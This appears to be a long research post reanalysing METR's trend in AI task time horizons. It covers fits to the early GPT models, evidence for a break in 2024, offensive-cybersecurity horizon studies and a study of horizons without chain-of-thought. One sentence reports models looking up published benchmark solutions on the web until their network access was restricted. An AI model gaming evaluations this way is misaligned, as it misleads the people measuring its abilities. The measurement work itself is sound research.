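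Temporal decay could affect HCAST more, since writing working code can require knowledge of current software libraries. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail nearly all HCAST tasks anyway, so the effect would mostly lower the horizons of GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 generation.

If temporal decay does affect SWAA, correcting for it would raise GPT-2's horizon the most, because GPT-2 is the oldest model. Growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 would then look even slower, which would strengthen Ruthenis's case for a break in the trend.

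### METR's case for an exponential

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because it fits very well with only two parameters. Its R², the share of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon that the line explains, is at least 0.96 in every version of their analysis. They also note that the trend since 2023, extended backwards, roughly matches the early values. They argue that with only twelve leading models, a more flexible curve would be more likely to fit noise than to predict well.

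The high R² is weaker evidence of a single trend than it appears, because almost any series that rises steadily through eleven doublings will have one. If horizons had doubled every 240 days until GPT-4o's release and every 120 days after that, with no noise, a single line through the paper's twelve release dates would still have an R² of about 0.99.

The early values are more useful for ruling out very different curves. Kwa and colleagues tried a linear curve, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic one, in which it becomes infinite at a finite date. Both fit poorly. By a rough calculation, linear growth from GPT-2 to o3's 94 minutes would give GPT-4 a horizon of about an hour, but METR measured 5.4 minutes.

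The simplest hyperbola is h = a/(T − t), where h is the horizon, t is the release date and T is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The curve of this form that passes through GPT-4 and o3 gives GPT-2 a horizon of nearly two minutes, almost 50 times the published value. The errors in the early values are probably all smaller than that, so the values are accurate enough to reject this curve.

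They can't reject every kind of faster-than-exponential growth. In a double exponential, for example, the doubling time shrinks steadily, and if it shrinks slowly enough, the curve looks almost like an ordinary exponential. Kwa and colleagues left this curve out because they feared overfitting.

### How the early values bend the curve

A simple way to test for faster-than-exponential growth is to add a squared term to the trend line:

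y = a + bx + cx²

As before, y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and x is the release date in years. The pace of growth is b + 2cx doublings per year, so it rises by 2c each year. Growth is exponential if c is zero and faster than exponential if c is positive.

In the best fit to the paper's twelve models, 2c is about 0.21. The doubling time falls from about 330 days at GPT-2's release to about 155 days at o3's, and the curve's squared error is more than a third lower than the straight line's. The next table shows how 2c changes with the early values. Each row starts from the published horizons.

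| Change | Yearly rise in pace (2c) |
|---|---|
| None | +0.21 |
| GPT-2 at 0.5 seconds | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 at 1.4 seconds (correcting for guessing) | +0.13 |
| GPT-3 at 5.5 seconds (a weaker original model) | +0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 at 20 seconds | +0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 at 100 seconds | +0.07 |
| 10 seconds added to all three horizons | +0.39 |
| All three horizons four times as long | +0.18 |

Raising GPT-2's horizon makes the trend curve upwards, while lowering it to 0.5 seconds makes the trend almost exactly exponential. That value is at the low end of the range that Kwa thought would barely affect the slope, so a change that hardly alters the doubling time can remove all the evidence of acceleration.

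Raising GPT-3.5's horizon has the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 is in the middle of the period, so a higher value makes the curve bulge upwards, which reduces the acceleration. It hardly affects the slope of the trend, but it affects the curvature nearly as much as GPT-2 does, and its horizon could plausibly be anywhere between 20 and 100 seconds.

If all three horizons are too short by the same factor, these effects almost cancel out. Timing overhead does not, because it lengthens GPT-2's horizon far more than GPT-3.5's. The case for faster-than-exponential growth is therefore considerably stronger when tasks are timed as in HCAST.

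### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis by an independent analyst, estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each model and the growth of ability over time in a single Bayesian model. It compares four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, the power law in January 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the S-shaped curve almost never reaches one.

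The main analysis uses only TH1.1, so it includes none of the three early models. A METR researcher commented that the older data go back to GPT-2 and would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law.

In an appendix, the analyst then added all of METR's older data, and the four curves' scores were even closer. The models released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve could not easily fit. None of the four curves can include a sudden change of pace, so their similar scores are not evidence that growth was smooth. The analyst considered a line with a break around the release of o1 but did not fit one.

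### Tests for a break

Kwa and colleagues suggest a more direct test. If growth stays faster than it was before 2024, they recommend using change-point analysis to find out whether the difference is statistically significant. This means fitting two lines that meet at a date estimated from the data, then checking whether the improvement over a single line is larger than chance would produce.

Outside analysts have since tested informally for a break in the trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online post, finds that two joined lines fit METR's record-setting models better than a single line, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The post repeats the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the breaks fall between late February and early May 2024, although 5% fall at the start of 2023 or earlier. Another post, *I didn't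 see any METR graph extrapolations*, uses a different penalty and puts the break in March 2024. It also finds that two joined lines fit better than a quadratic.

These penalties are probably too lenient, because a search over many possible dates has more chances to fit noise than a test of one date chosen in advance. The exact date is also uncertain. No record-setting model in METR's series came out between November 2023 and May 2024, so the date depends on where the two lines cross.

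Other measures show a similar change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one index of ability, reports that progress became 1.95 times as fast after a break in April 2024. This is just below the twofold speed-up that the paper sets as its threshold for detecting an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they predict later models' performance. On METR's horizons and two other measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI used METR's data only from 2023 onwards, so this comparison can't show whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit the older line.

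A break in early 2024 doesn't match either explanation perfectly. It comes more than a year after ChatGPT's release, which counts against Ruthenis's date, and several months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview.

The break might come from measuring ability in minutes. The leading models at the time had horizons of about nine minutes. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems, so horizons can grow quickly. But Nguyen and Fithian, who found this flat range, also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to horizons estimated by METR's method, which suggests that the flat range isn't the main cause of the break.

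The evidence for a break depends on including the early models, because without them only two versions of GPT-4 remain before 2024. It depends much less on their exact horizons. A line through the five leading models up to the end of 2023 has a doubling time of 220 days, compared with 109 days from 2024 onwards. Setting GPT-2's horizon to 0.5 seconds shortens the earlier doubling time to 178 days, and adding ten seconds to all three early horizons lengthens it to 312 days. Changing GPT-2 alone would bring the earlier doubling time down to 109 days only if GPT-2's horizon were about 2.5 milliseconds.

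## Offensive cybersecurity: the same method on other tasks

Several studies have used METR's method on hacking tasks, and two of them include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026).

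Most of the gap between the doubling times of 5 and 9.8 months comes from GPT-2, whose horizon is a small fraction of a second in the first study and about 30 seconds in the second. METR's estimate of 2.4 seconds is between the two, but they differ by a factor of a thousand, so they can't be used to confirm it.

### How Peters tested the early models

Peters used five benchmarks with 552 tasks, which take people between half a second and 25 hours. Two of them consist of short tasks in Bash, a language for typing commands into a computer's terminal. He wrote one of these, CyBashBench, for much the same purpose as METR's SWAA. In most of its tasks, the model writes a command or completes part of one, and in the rest it picks the right command from four options. In the other, NL2Bash, the model writes a command that does what an English sentence describes. An AI model, o4-mini, judged whether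 each answer would work.

The remaining three benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or system and find a hidden piece of text. These benchmarks supply nearly all of the longer tasks.

Peters ran gpt2-xl (the largest version of GPT-2) and davinci-002 (the same substitute for GPT-3 that METR used) on the Bash tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. He didn't run either model on the 190 capture-the-flag challenges. He assigned both zeros instead, which he considers a fair assessment. METR did run davinci-002 on its longer tasks, so Peters's series has one more early model with assigned zeros than METR's. For GPT-3.5 he used gpt-3.5-turbo, which could attempt the challenges in an agent scaffold with a limit of 15 or 25 tool calls. No model attempted a task more than once.

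Peters plots the early horizons without listing their values, but his trend line gives a good estimate of GPT-2's. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes, and he dates GPT-2 to November 2019, 67 months before the last model in the trend. At one doubling every five months, that is 13.4 doublings, so the line starts at about 0.03 seconds. The line's R² is 0.94 over seven models, so GPT-2's point can be at most about six times higher than the line. Its horizon is therefore almost certainly below half a second.

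GPT-2's horizon of 0.03 seconds comes from extending a curve far below the length of the shortest task. The midpoint of CyBashBench's range, on a logarithmic scale, is 5.5 seconds. In METR's formula, a horizon of 0.03 seconds means that GPT-2 succeeds on about 1% of 5.5-second tasks if the slope β is 0.87, METR's average, or about 7% if β is 0.5. At scores this low, the horizon depends mostly on the slope. A model that succeeds on 7% of these tasks has a horizon of 0.03 seconds if β is 0.5 and 0.3 seconds if β is 0.87, a difference of more than three doublings.

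GPT-2 got 40% on SWAA, where people also need about 5.5 seconds for a typical question. Part of the difference between its SWAA and CyBashBench scores must come from guessing. Half or more of the SWAA questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would get roughly 13% to 19%. On CyBashBench it would get only about 4%, if the benchmark has equal numbers of tasks in each of its six formats.

CyBashBench may also be harder for a language model than its human times suggest. Peters restricted it to tasks that security experts do often, because frequent practice makes people fast. An expert can type a familiar command in two seconds, but the same command may still be hard for a model that saw few like it in training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes its own time horizons for hacking, similarly warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

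### What Lyptus changed

In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) named three weaknesses of his first study. Each model had only one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the data on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. He and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned to add tasks that use real security flaws in real software, run each model three to five times per task, and pay a professional for better time estimates.

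The work became the Lyptus study. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page about one of his research grants, that his funding led to the founding of Lyptus. The second study is therefore a revision of the first by some of the same people. It uses all five original benchmarks, including CyBashBench.

Clark reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, and that ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The models include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the next after those are Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, from 2024. The newest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, have horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours.

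The value for GPT-2 comes from a chart caption in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The caption gives a rise from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours for the newest models, or about 8.6 doublings. Over the seven years from GPT-2's announcement in February 2019 to those models, that is one doubling every 9.8 months, which agrees with the published rate.

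Neither Clark nor The Decoder gives horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, describes the prompts for the early models, or mentions assigned zeros. Lyptus must have used a substitute for GPT-3, most likely davinci-002, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original model two years earlier.

### Why the first study's doubling time is so much shorter

The two studies differ in their human times, their models and their early horizons. An unsigned online summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, lists the range of human times for each benchmark. The table compares these ranges with Peters's. The last column shows how much longer the midpoint of each range is in the second study, on a logarithmic scale.

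| Benchmark | Success means | Human times, Peters | Human times, Lyptus | Increase in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | a correct command or part of one | 1–30 seconds | 5 seconds–5.6 minutes | 7.5 times |
| NL2Bash | a correct command | 4 seconds–4 minutes | 9.5 seconds–18 minutes | 3.3 times |
| InterCode-CTF | finding the hidden text | 10 seconds–10 minutes | 4.5–41 minutes | 11 times |
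| NYU CTF | finding the hidden text | 2 minutes–6 hours | 35 minutes–6.8 hours | 4.5 times |
| CyBench | finding the hidden text | 2 minutes–25 hours | 37 minutes–6.3 hours | 2.2 times |

Some of these increases may come from the choice of tasks, since Lyptus used about half as many. But Peters had reason to expect his times to be too short. For CyBench, he mostly used the time of the first team to solve each challenge, and these teams are among the best in the world. When a commenter objected that a typical expert would take longer, Peters agreed and said he had also relied mainly on these times to estimate how long the other challenges would take.

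Any such horizon depends on which people the AI systems are compared with. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) computed one from a hacking competition with thousands of teams and reports it relative to the top 1% of teams. A slower reference group would have made the AI systems' horizons longer, even if they solved the same tasks.

Longer human times probably explain much of the gap between recent models' results in Lyptus's study and in Peters's. Lyptus's trend, traced back from the newest models at one doubling every 5.7 months, gives a model from June 2025 a horizon of about an hour, ten times Peters's six minutes. The three capture-the-flag benchmarks have tasks of roughly that length, and their midpoint human times rose by a factor of 2.2 to 11 between the two studies.

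If GPT-2's horizon had also risen tenfold, the doubling time would still be five months. Instead, it rose about a thousandfold, from 0.03 seconds to 30 seconds. The extra factor of a hundred removes 6.6 of the 13.4 doublings in Peters's trend, leaving 6.8 in 67 months. That is one doubling every 9.9 months, almost exactly Lyptus's figure.

The formula for how much one model moves a fitted line gives a similar result. GPT-2 accounts for 35% of the sum of squared distances from the mean release date in Peters's seven-model trend, so changing only its horizon from 0.03 to 30 seconds would lengthen the trend's doubling time from 5 months to 8.6.

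The new human times can't explain this by themselves. CyBashBench's midpoint rose 7.5-fold, which would raise GPT-2's horizon only from 0.03 seconds to about 0.25. To reach 30 seconds, GPT-2 would have to succeed on roughly 45% of tasks that take humans 41 seconds, the new midpoint, whereas Peters's trend implies 1% to 7%. Better prompts, more lenient grading or an easier selection of tasks could each have raised its score. Peters had planned further work on prompts and grading to give models a fair chance, but a rise in success rate from a few per cent to nearly half is very large for a model this weak.

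The set of models explains little of the gap. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and Gemini, but their developers had withdrawn them, so his trend has no model between March 2022 and June 2024. Lyptus added many models from the years after that, when time horizons grew fast, which should have made its long-run doubling time shorter. Peters also dates GPT-2 to the release of its largest version, almost nine months later than METR does. With METR's dates for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and every model on his trend line, his doubling time would be about 5.4 months.

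### The same slow start as in METR's data

Lyptus's trend since 2019 is slower than its trend since 2024, as in METR's data.

| Study | GPT-2's horizon | Doubling time since 2019 | Doubling time since 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, TH1 | 2.4 seconds | 6.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 |
| METR, TH1.1 | 2.4 seconds | 6.5 months | 2.9 months | 2.2 |
| Peters | about 0.03 seconds (trend line) | about 5 months | – | – |
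| Lyptus | about 30 seconds | 9.8 months | 5.7 months | 1.7 |

The ratios are close, even though hacking horizons grow more slowly than METR's in both periods. This would support a real change of pace around 2024 only if GPT-2's 30-second horizon is right. Extending Lyptus's recent rate back from its newest models gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.4 seconds if we date the model to February 2019, or 1.2 seconds if we date it to November. Peters's results, combined with Lyptus's human times, would give it about 0.25 seconds. The slow start therefore disappears if GPT-2 did as badly on Lyptus's tasks as it did on Peters's.

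Peters's study can't show whether growth sped up, because he gives no separate rate for recent models and the four in his trend all came out within one year.

Training data and web access could also affect the comparison between early and late models. Peters thinks many of his tasks were almost certainly in many models' training data, since the benchmarks are public. He also caught some models searching the web for published solutions, and then restricted their network access. GPT-2 is older than much of this material and had no web access, so both problems would mostly raise the later horizons and make growth look faster. Lyptus drew on the same public benchmarks, so its results may have the same bias.

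Larger computing budgets also favour the newest models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. A larger budget would hardly help GPT-2, with its short context window. Starting from GPT-2's 30 seconds, the horizon doubles every 9.8 months if GPT-5.3 Codex's is 3.1 hours, and every 8.1 months if it is 10.5 hours. But according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so the second attempt could only raise its score, and some of the gain may be luck.

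### How independent the evidence is

The cyber studies do add evidence to METR's results, because an error in SWAA's questions or in METR's timing of humans would not affect them. People outside METR chose different tasks, set the human times in a different way and mostly asked models to write commands, whereas SWAA often asks them to choose from a list of options.

Other errors would affect all three series, because they all use the same kind of curve, measure difficulty by human time, and begin with GPT-2 and later stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If davinci-002 is too strong a stand-in, it distorts every series that uses it. In Peters's study, as in METR's, the early horizons also come from short questions in a simple prompt, while those of later models come mainly from runs in an agent scaffold. Lyptus's mix of benchmarks is similarly divided between short commands and long challenges.

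Kwa and colleagues argued that an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Between the two cyber studies, the horizons of recent models rose about tenfold and GPT-2's rose about a thousandfold, so the argument fails here for the early models. Lyptus's rate since 2024 doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the early models.

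Both studies' data are public, so researchers can compare GPT-2's success rate on CyBashBench in each. If it was a few per cent in both, the 30-second horizon comes from the fit or the choice of tasks. If it was close to half in the second study, they can compare the prompts and the grading next.

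## Answers without written reasoning: one test format for every model

In METR's series and in both cyber studies, the horizons of early and later models are based mainly on different kinds of test. It would be fairer to give every model the same questions in the same way. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026), known as Think Fast, comes closest to this. It reports results for 14 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of 2026, which all had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

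Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers read it to check what a model is planning, so they want to know how much a model can work out without it. No model in the study's main trend needs a scaffold, so the study is useful for checking METR's early values, although it was not designed for that.

### One format, several clocks

The full suite has more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning. The main trend uses only questions with short answers. Ward and colleagues wrote a prompt for each benchmark and restricted the form of the reply so that models could not write out their reasoning before answering. Questions like these can fairly test a model like davinci-002, which could not follow the command format of METR's scaffold.

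Some problems with the early models remain. In replies to readers, the researchers said they replaced the models OpenAI had withdrawn with the closest public ones, as METR did. If they too used davinci-002 in place of GPT-3, their horizon for GPT-3 is probably too long as well. One reader asked whether the prompts contained enough worked examples for GPT-3, which needed more careful prompting than later models.

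The study handles guessing better than METR does. According to a reader who rebuilt part of the analysis, it rescales multiple-choice scores so that pure chance counts as zero. The horizon is therefore roughly the task length at which a model would answer half of the questions correctly without lucky guesses, which lengthen GPT-2's horizon in METR's series.

Human time is the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no help from a language model. The test format is the same for every model, but the human times were obtained in different ways. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times after giving it examples of human times.

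Estimated times can distort a trend if they are wrong by different factors on easy and hard tasks. Kwa and colleagues had this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Its annotators had underestimated how long METR's contractors would need, especially on the easiest tasks. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, and the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. If Claude's estimates are too low for the shortest questions, the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 would also be too short.

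Ward and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty without any human times. They ran o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, eight times on each question and took the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt as the question's difficulty. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, which should lose little information, since the other models rarely solved these without reasoning.

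For both measures, they then estimated horizons by METR's method.

### A doubling time of about a year

The horizon doubled every 373 days when measured in human time and every 437 days when measured in o3-mini's tokens. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes of human time and about 1,500 o3-mini tokens.

The 95% interval for the first doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. It is wide because Ward and colleagues resampled whole benchmarks as well as questions and attempts, and allowed for errors in the human times. METR's 207 days is inside it, so the difference between the two trends could be partly noise. The interval for tokens is narrower, at 341 to 571 days, but it does not allow for errors in the token counts. The token doubling time also cannot be compared directly with METR's, because twice as many tokens need not mean twice as many minutes.

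The study builds on work by Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, who measured horizons without written reasoning on mathematics problems in December 2025. He found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months (about 274 days). He used a language model to estimate how long the problems take humans. Claude Opus 4.5 is older than GPT-5.5, yet its horizon on mathematics is slightly longer than GPT-5.5's on the broader suite, so the horizon depends heavily on the choice of questions. The doubling time also depends on that choice, but less. Ward and colleagues got doubling times between 246 and 387 days when they split their questions by subject.

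Their result also changed little when they added tasks with longer answers or many steps, or used only questions with measured human times. A reader quotes the paper's figure for those questions alone as 349 days, with an interval from 166 to 1,883 days. The central estimate is reassuring, but the interval reaches five years, so the measured times alone are weak evidence of the pace.

Dropping any single model did not change the result much either. If the trend line includes GPT-2, this is a demanding check, because GPT-2 has so much leverage. The slope would stay about the same without it only if GPT-2 was already close to the line through the other models.

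It is unclear whether the line includes GPT-2. Ward and colleagues describe the yearly doubling as a trend since 2019, but one reader of the paper wrote that the main fit excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3. The researchers answered other points from this reader but did not dispute that one. If the reader is right, the 373-day doubling time comes from GPT-3.5 and its successors, and dropping one model at a time does not test how much GPT-2 and GPT-3 affect it.

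### Where the two trends part

Ward and colleagues write that their trend and METR's diverge after GPT-4. They attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning that models write out, and much less to what a model can work out in a single pass through its network. They give METR's doubling time as 182 days, about half of their own. METR's own figures for all years are somewhat longer, so the ratio is slightly less than two.

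Their summary plots each model's horizon but lists no values for the early ones, so the table below gives rough estimates from the trend line. The line reaches seven minutes at the start of 2028, and the table halves that for every 373 days before then. Starting from GPT-5.5's three minutes instead would make every value in the third column about a third longer.

| Model | METR's horizon (TH1) | Trend line without written reasoning | METR's horizon divided by the line |
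|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.4 seconds | 1.0 second | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8.9 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 seconds | 8 seconds | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 16 seconds | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 36 seconds | 16 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 67 seconds | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 170 |

The two studies use different questions, so a constant ratio in the last column would mean that both show the same pace of progress. The ratio rises by less than a factor of two from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. METR's horizon doubles 3.9 times in those three years and the line doubles 3.0 times, which is a small difference given the width of the interval.

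However, this agreement is weak evidence about the scaffold, because METR's early horizons already come mainly from direct answers. Over this stretch, the two studies use nearly the same kind of test with different questions. The agreement is better evidence that METR's 66 questions are not badly unrepresentative, but only if GPT-2 and GPT-3 really are near the line.

Only the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could reveal a scaffold problem, because that is where METR's evidence switches from SWAA to HCAST. METR's horizon doubles 3.2 times in that year, but it would double only once if it followed the line.

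One possibility is that the line is a poor guide to the early models, and that horizons without written reasoning grew about as fast as METR's until GPT-4. This is the natural reading of the claim that the trends diverge only after GPT-4, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady doubling every 373 days since 2019. METR's horizon doubled seven times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If horizons without written reasoning also doubled seven times by March 2023, and three more times by GPT-5.5, they would have doubled every 260 days or so on average. The two claims are much easier to reconcile if the main fit leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

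On this reading, the scaffold is unlikely to explain METR's early slope, because models that never used a scaffold improved just as fast.

Alternatively, the early models may really be close to the line. In that case, METR's horizons grow by about three more doublings from GPT-2 to GPT-4 than horizons based on direct answers do, and 2.2 of those extra doublings occur in the step to GPT-4. If the change of format caused all 2.2, METR's three early horizons would be too short by that amount compared with the later ones. Correcting them would lengthen the paper's doubling time from 207 days to about 277.

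That is close to a worst case. HCAST tasks let a model write down its reasoning, run code and react to errors, and GPT-4 may have been much better at this than GPT-3.5. A test of direct answers would miss such an improvement even if METR's scaffold put neither model at a disadvantage. So a gap between the trends at this point could come from a real gain in GPT-4, a scaffold that held GPT-3.5 back, or both.

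The first reading seems more likely, since the researchers compared the two trends directly and place the split after GPT-4. Separate horizons for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the direct format would largely settle which reading is right. A gap of about three doublings would mean the jump in METR's series is probably real, while a gap of one doubling would leave the scaffold as a possible cause.

The table shows a second widening, between GPT-4o and o3. METR used scaffolds for both models, so the switch from SWAA to HCAST cannot be the cause. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out between the two, which fits Ward and colleagues' explanation.

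### What direct answers leave out

The uniform format suits base models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 better than reasoning models such as o3. OpenAI trained o3 to reason first and to use tools, and the test allows neither. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a forced short answer may be so unfamiliar to a reasoning model that the model scores below its real ability. Their doubling time is therefore too long as a measure of what AI systems can get done, even if every horizon is correct for the format.

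METR's choice has the opposite fault, because METR gave newer models more suitable software than older ones. Neither series tests each model under the conditions in which it does best. Those conditions would probably be close to the direct format for GPT-2 and to METR's scaffold for o3. A trend based on each model's best conditions might be close to METR's, provided that GPT-3.5 got a scaffold it could use.

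Research at OpenAI helps explain why direct answers should track progress between the early models well. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also help. GPT-3 was larger than GPT-2 but trained on the same task of predicting text, so direct answers should fully reflect the progress between them. Much of the later progress came from training models to use written reasoning, and direct answers cannot measure that progress.

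The easiest and hardest questions also lack variety. One reader found that many of the easiest questions in the main suite are arithmetic, so the weakest models' horizons may depend on a narrow set of questions, as they do with SWAA. Only one benchmark in the main fit has questions that typically take people more than half an hour. The researchers replied that leaving out any one benchmark does not materially change their conclusions about the trend.

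The shortage of hard questions matters more for the newest models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up on the same suite, estimates that OpenAI's September 2026 model has a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. AISI measured 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The estimate is rough because Astra scores at least 98% on 10 of the follow-up's 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the S-shaped curve no longer fits well.

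Even so, Astra is far above the trend. At one doubling every 373 days, the trend line gives a horizon of just under three minutes for September 2026 and does not reach 15 minutes until early 2029. Including Astra would shorten the doubling time and bring it closer to METR's. A single new model can therefore change the doubling time noticeably, so the yearly doubling is not a fixed standard for judging METR's early slope.
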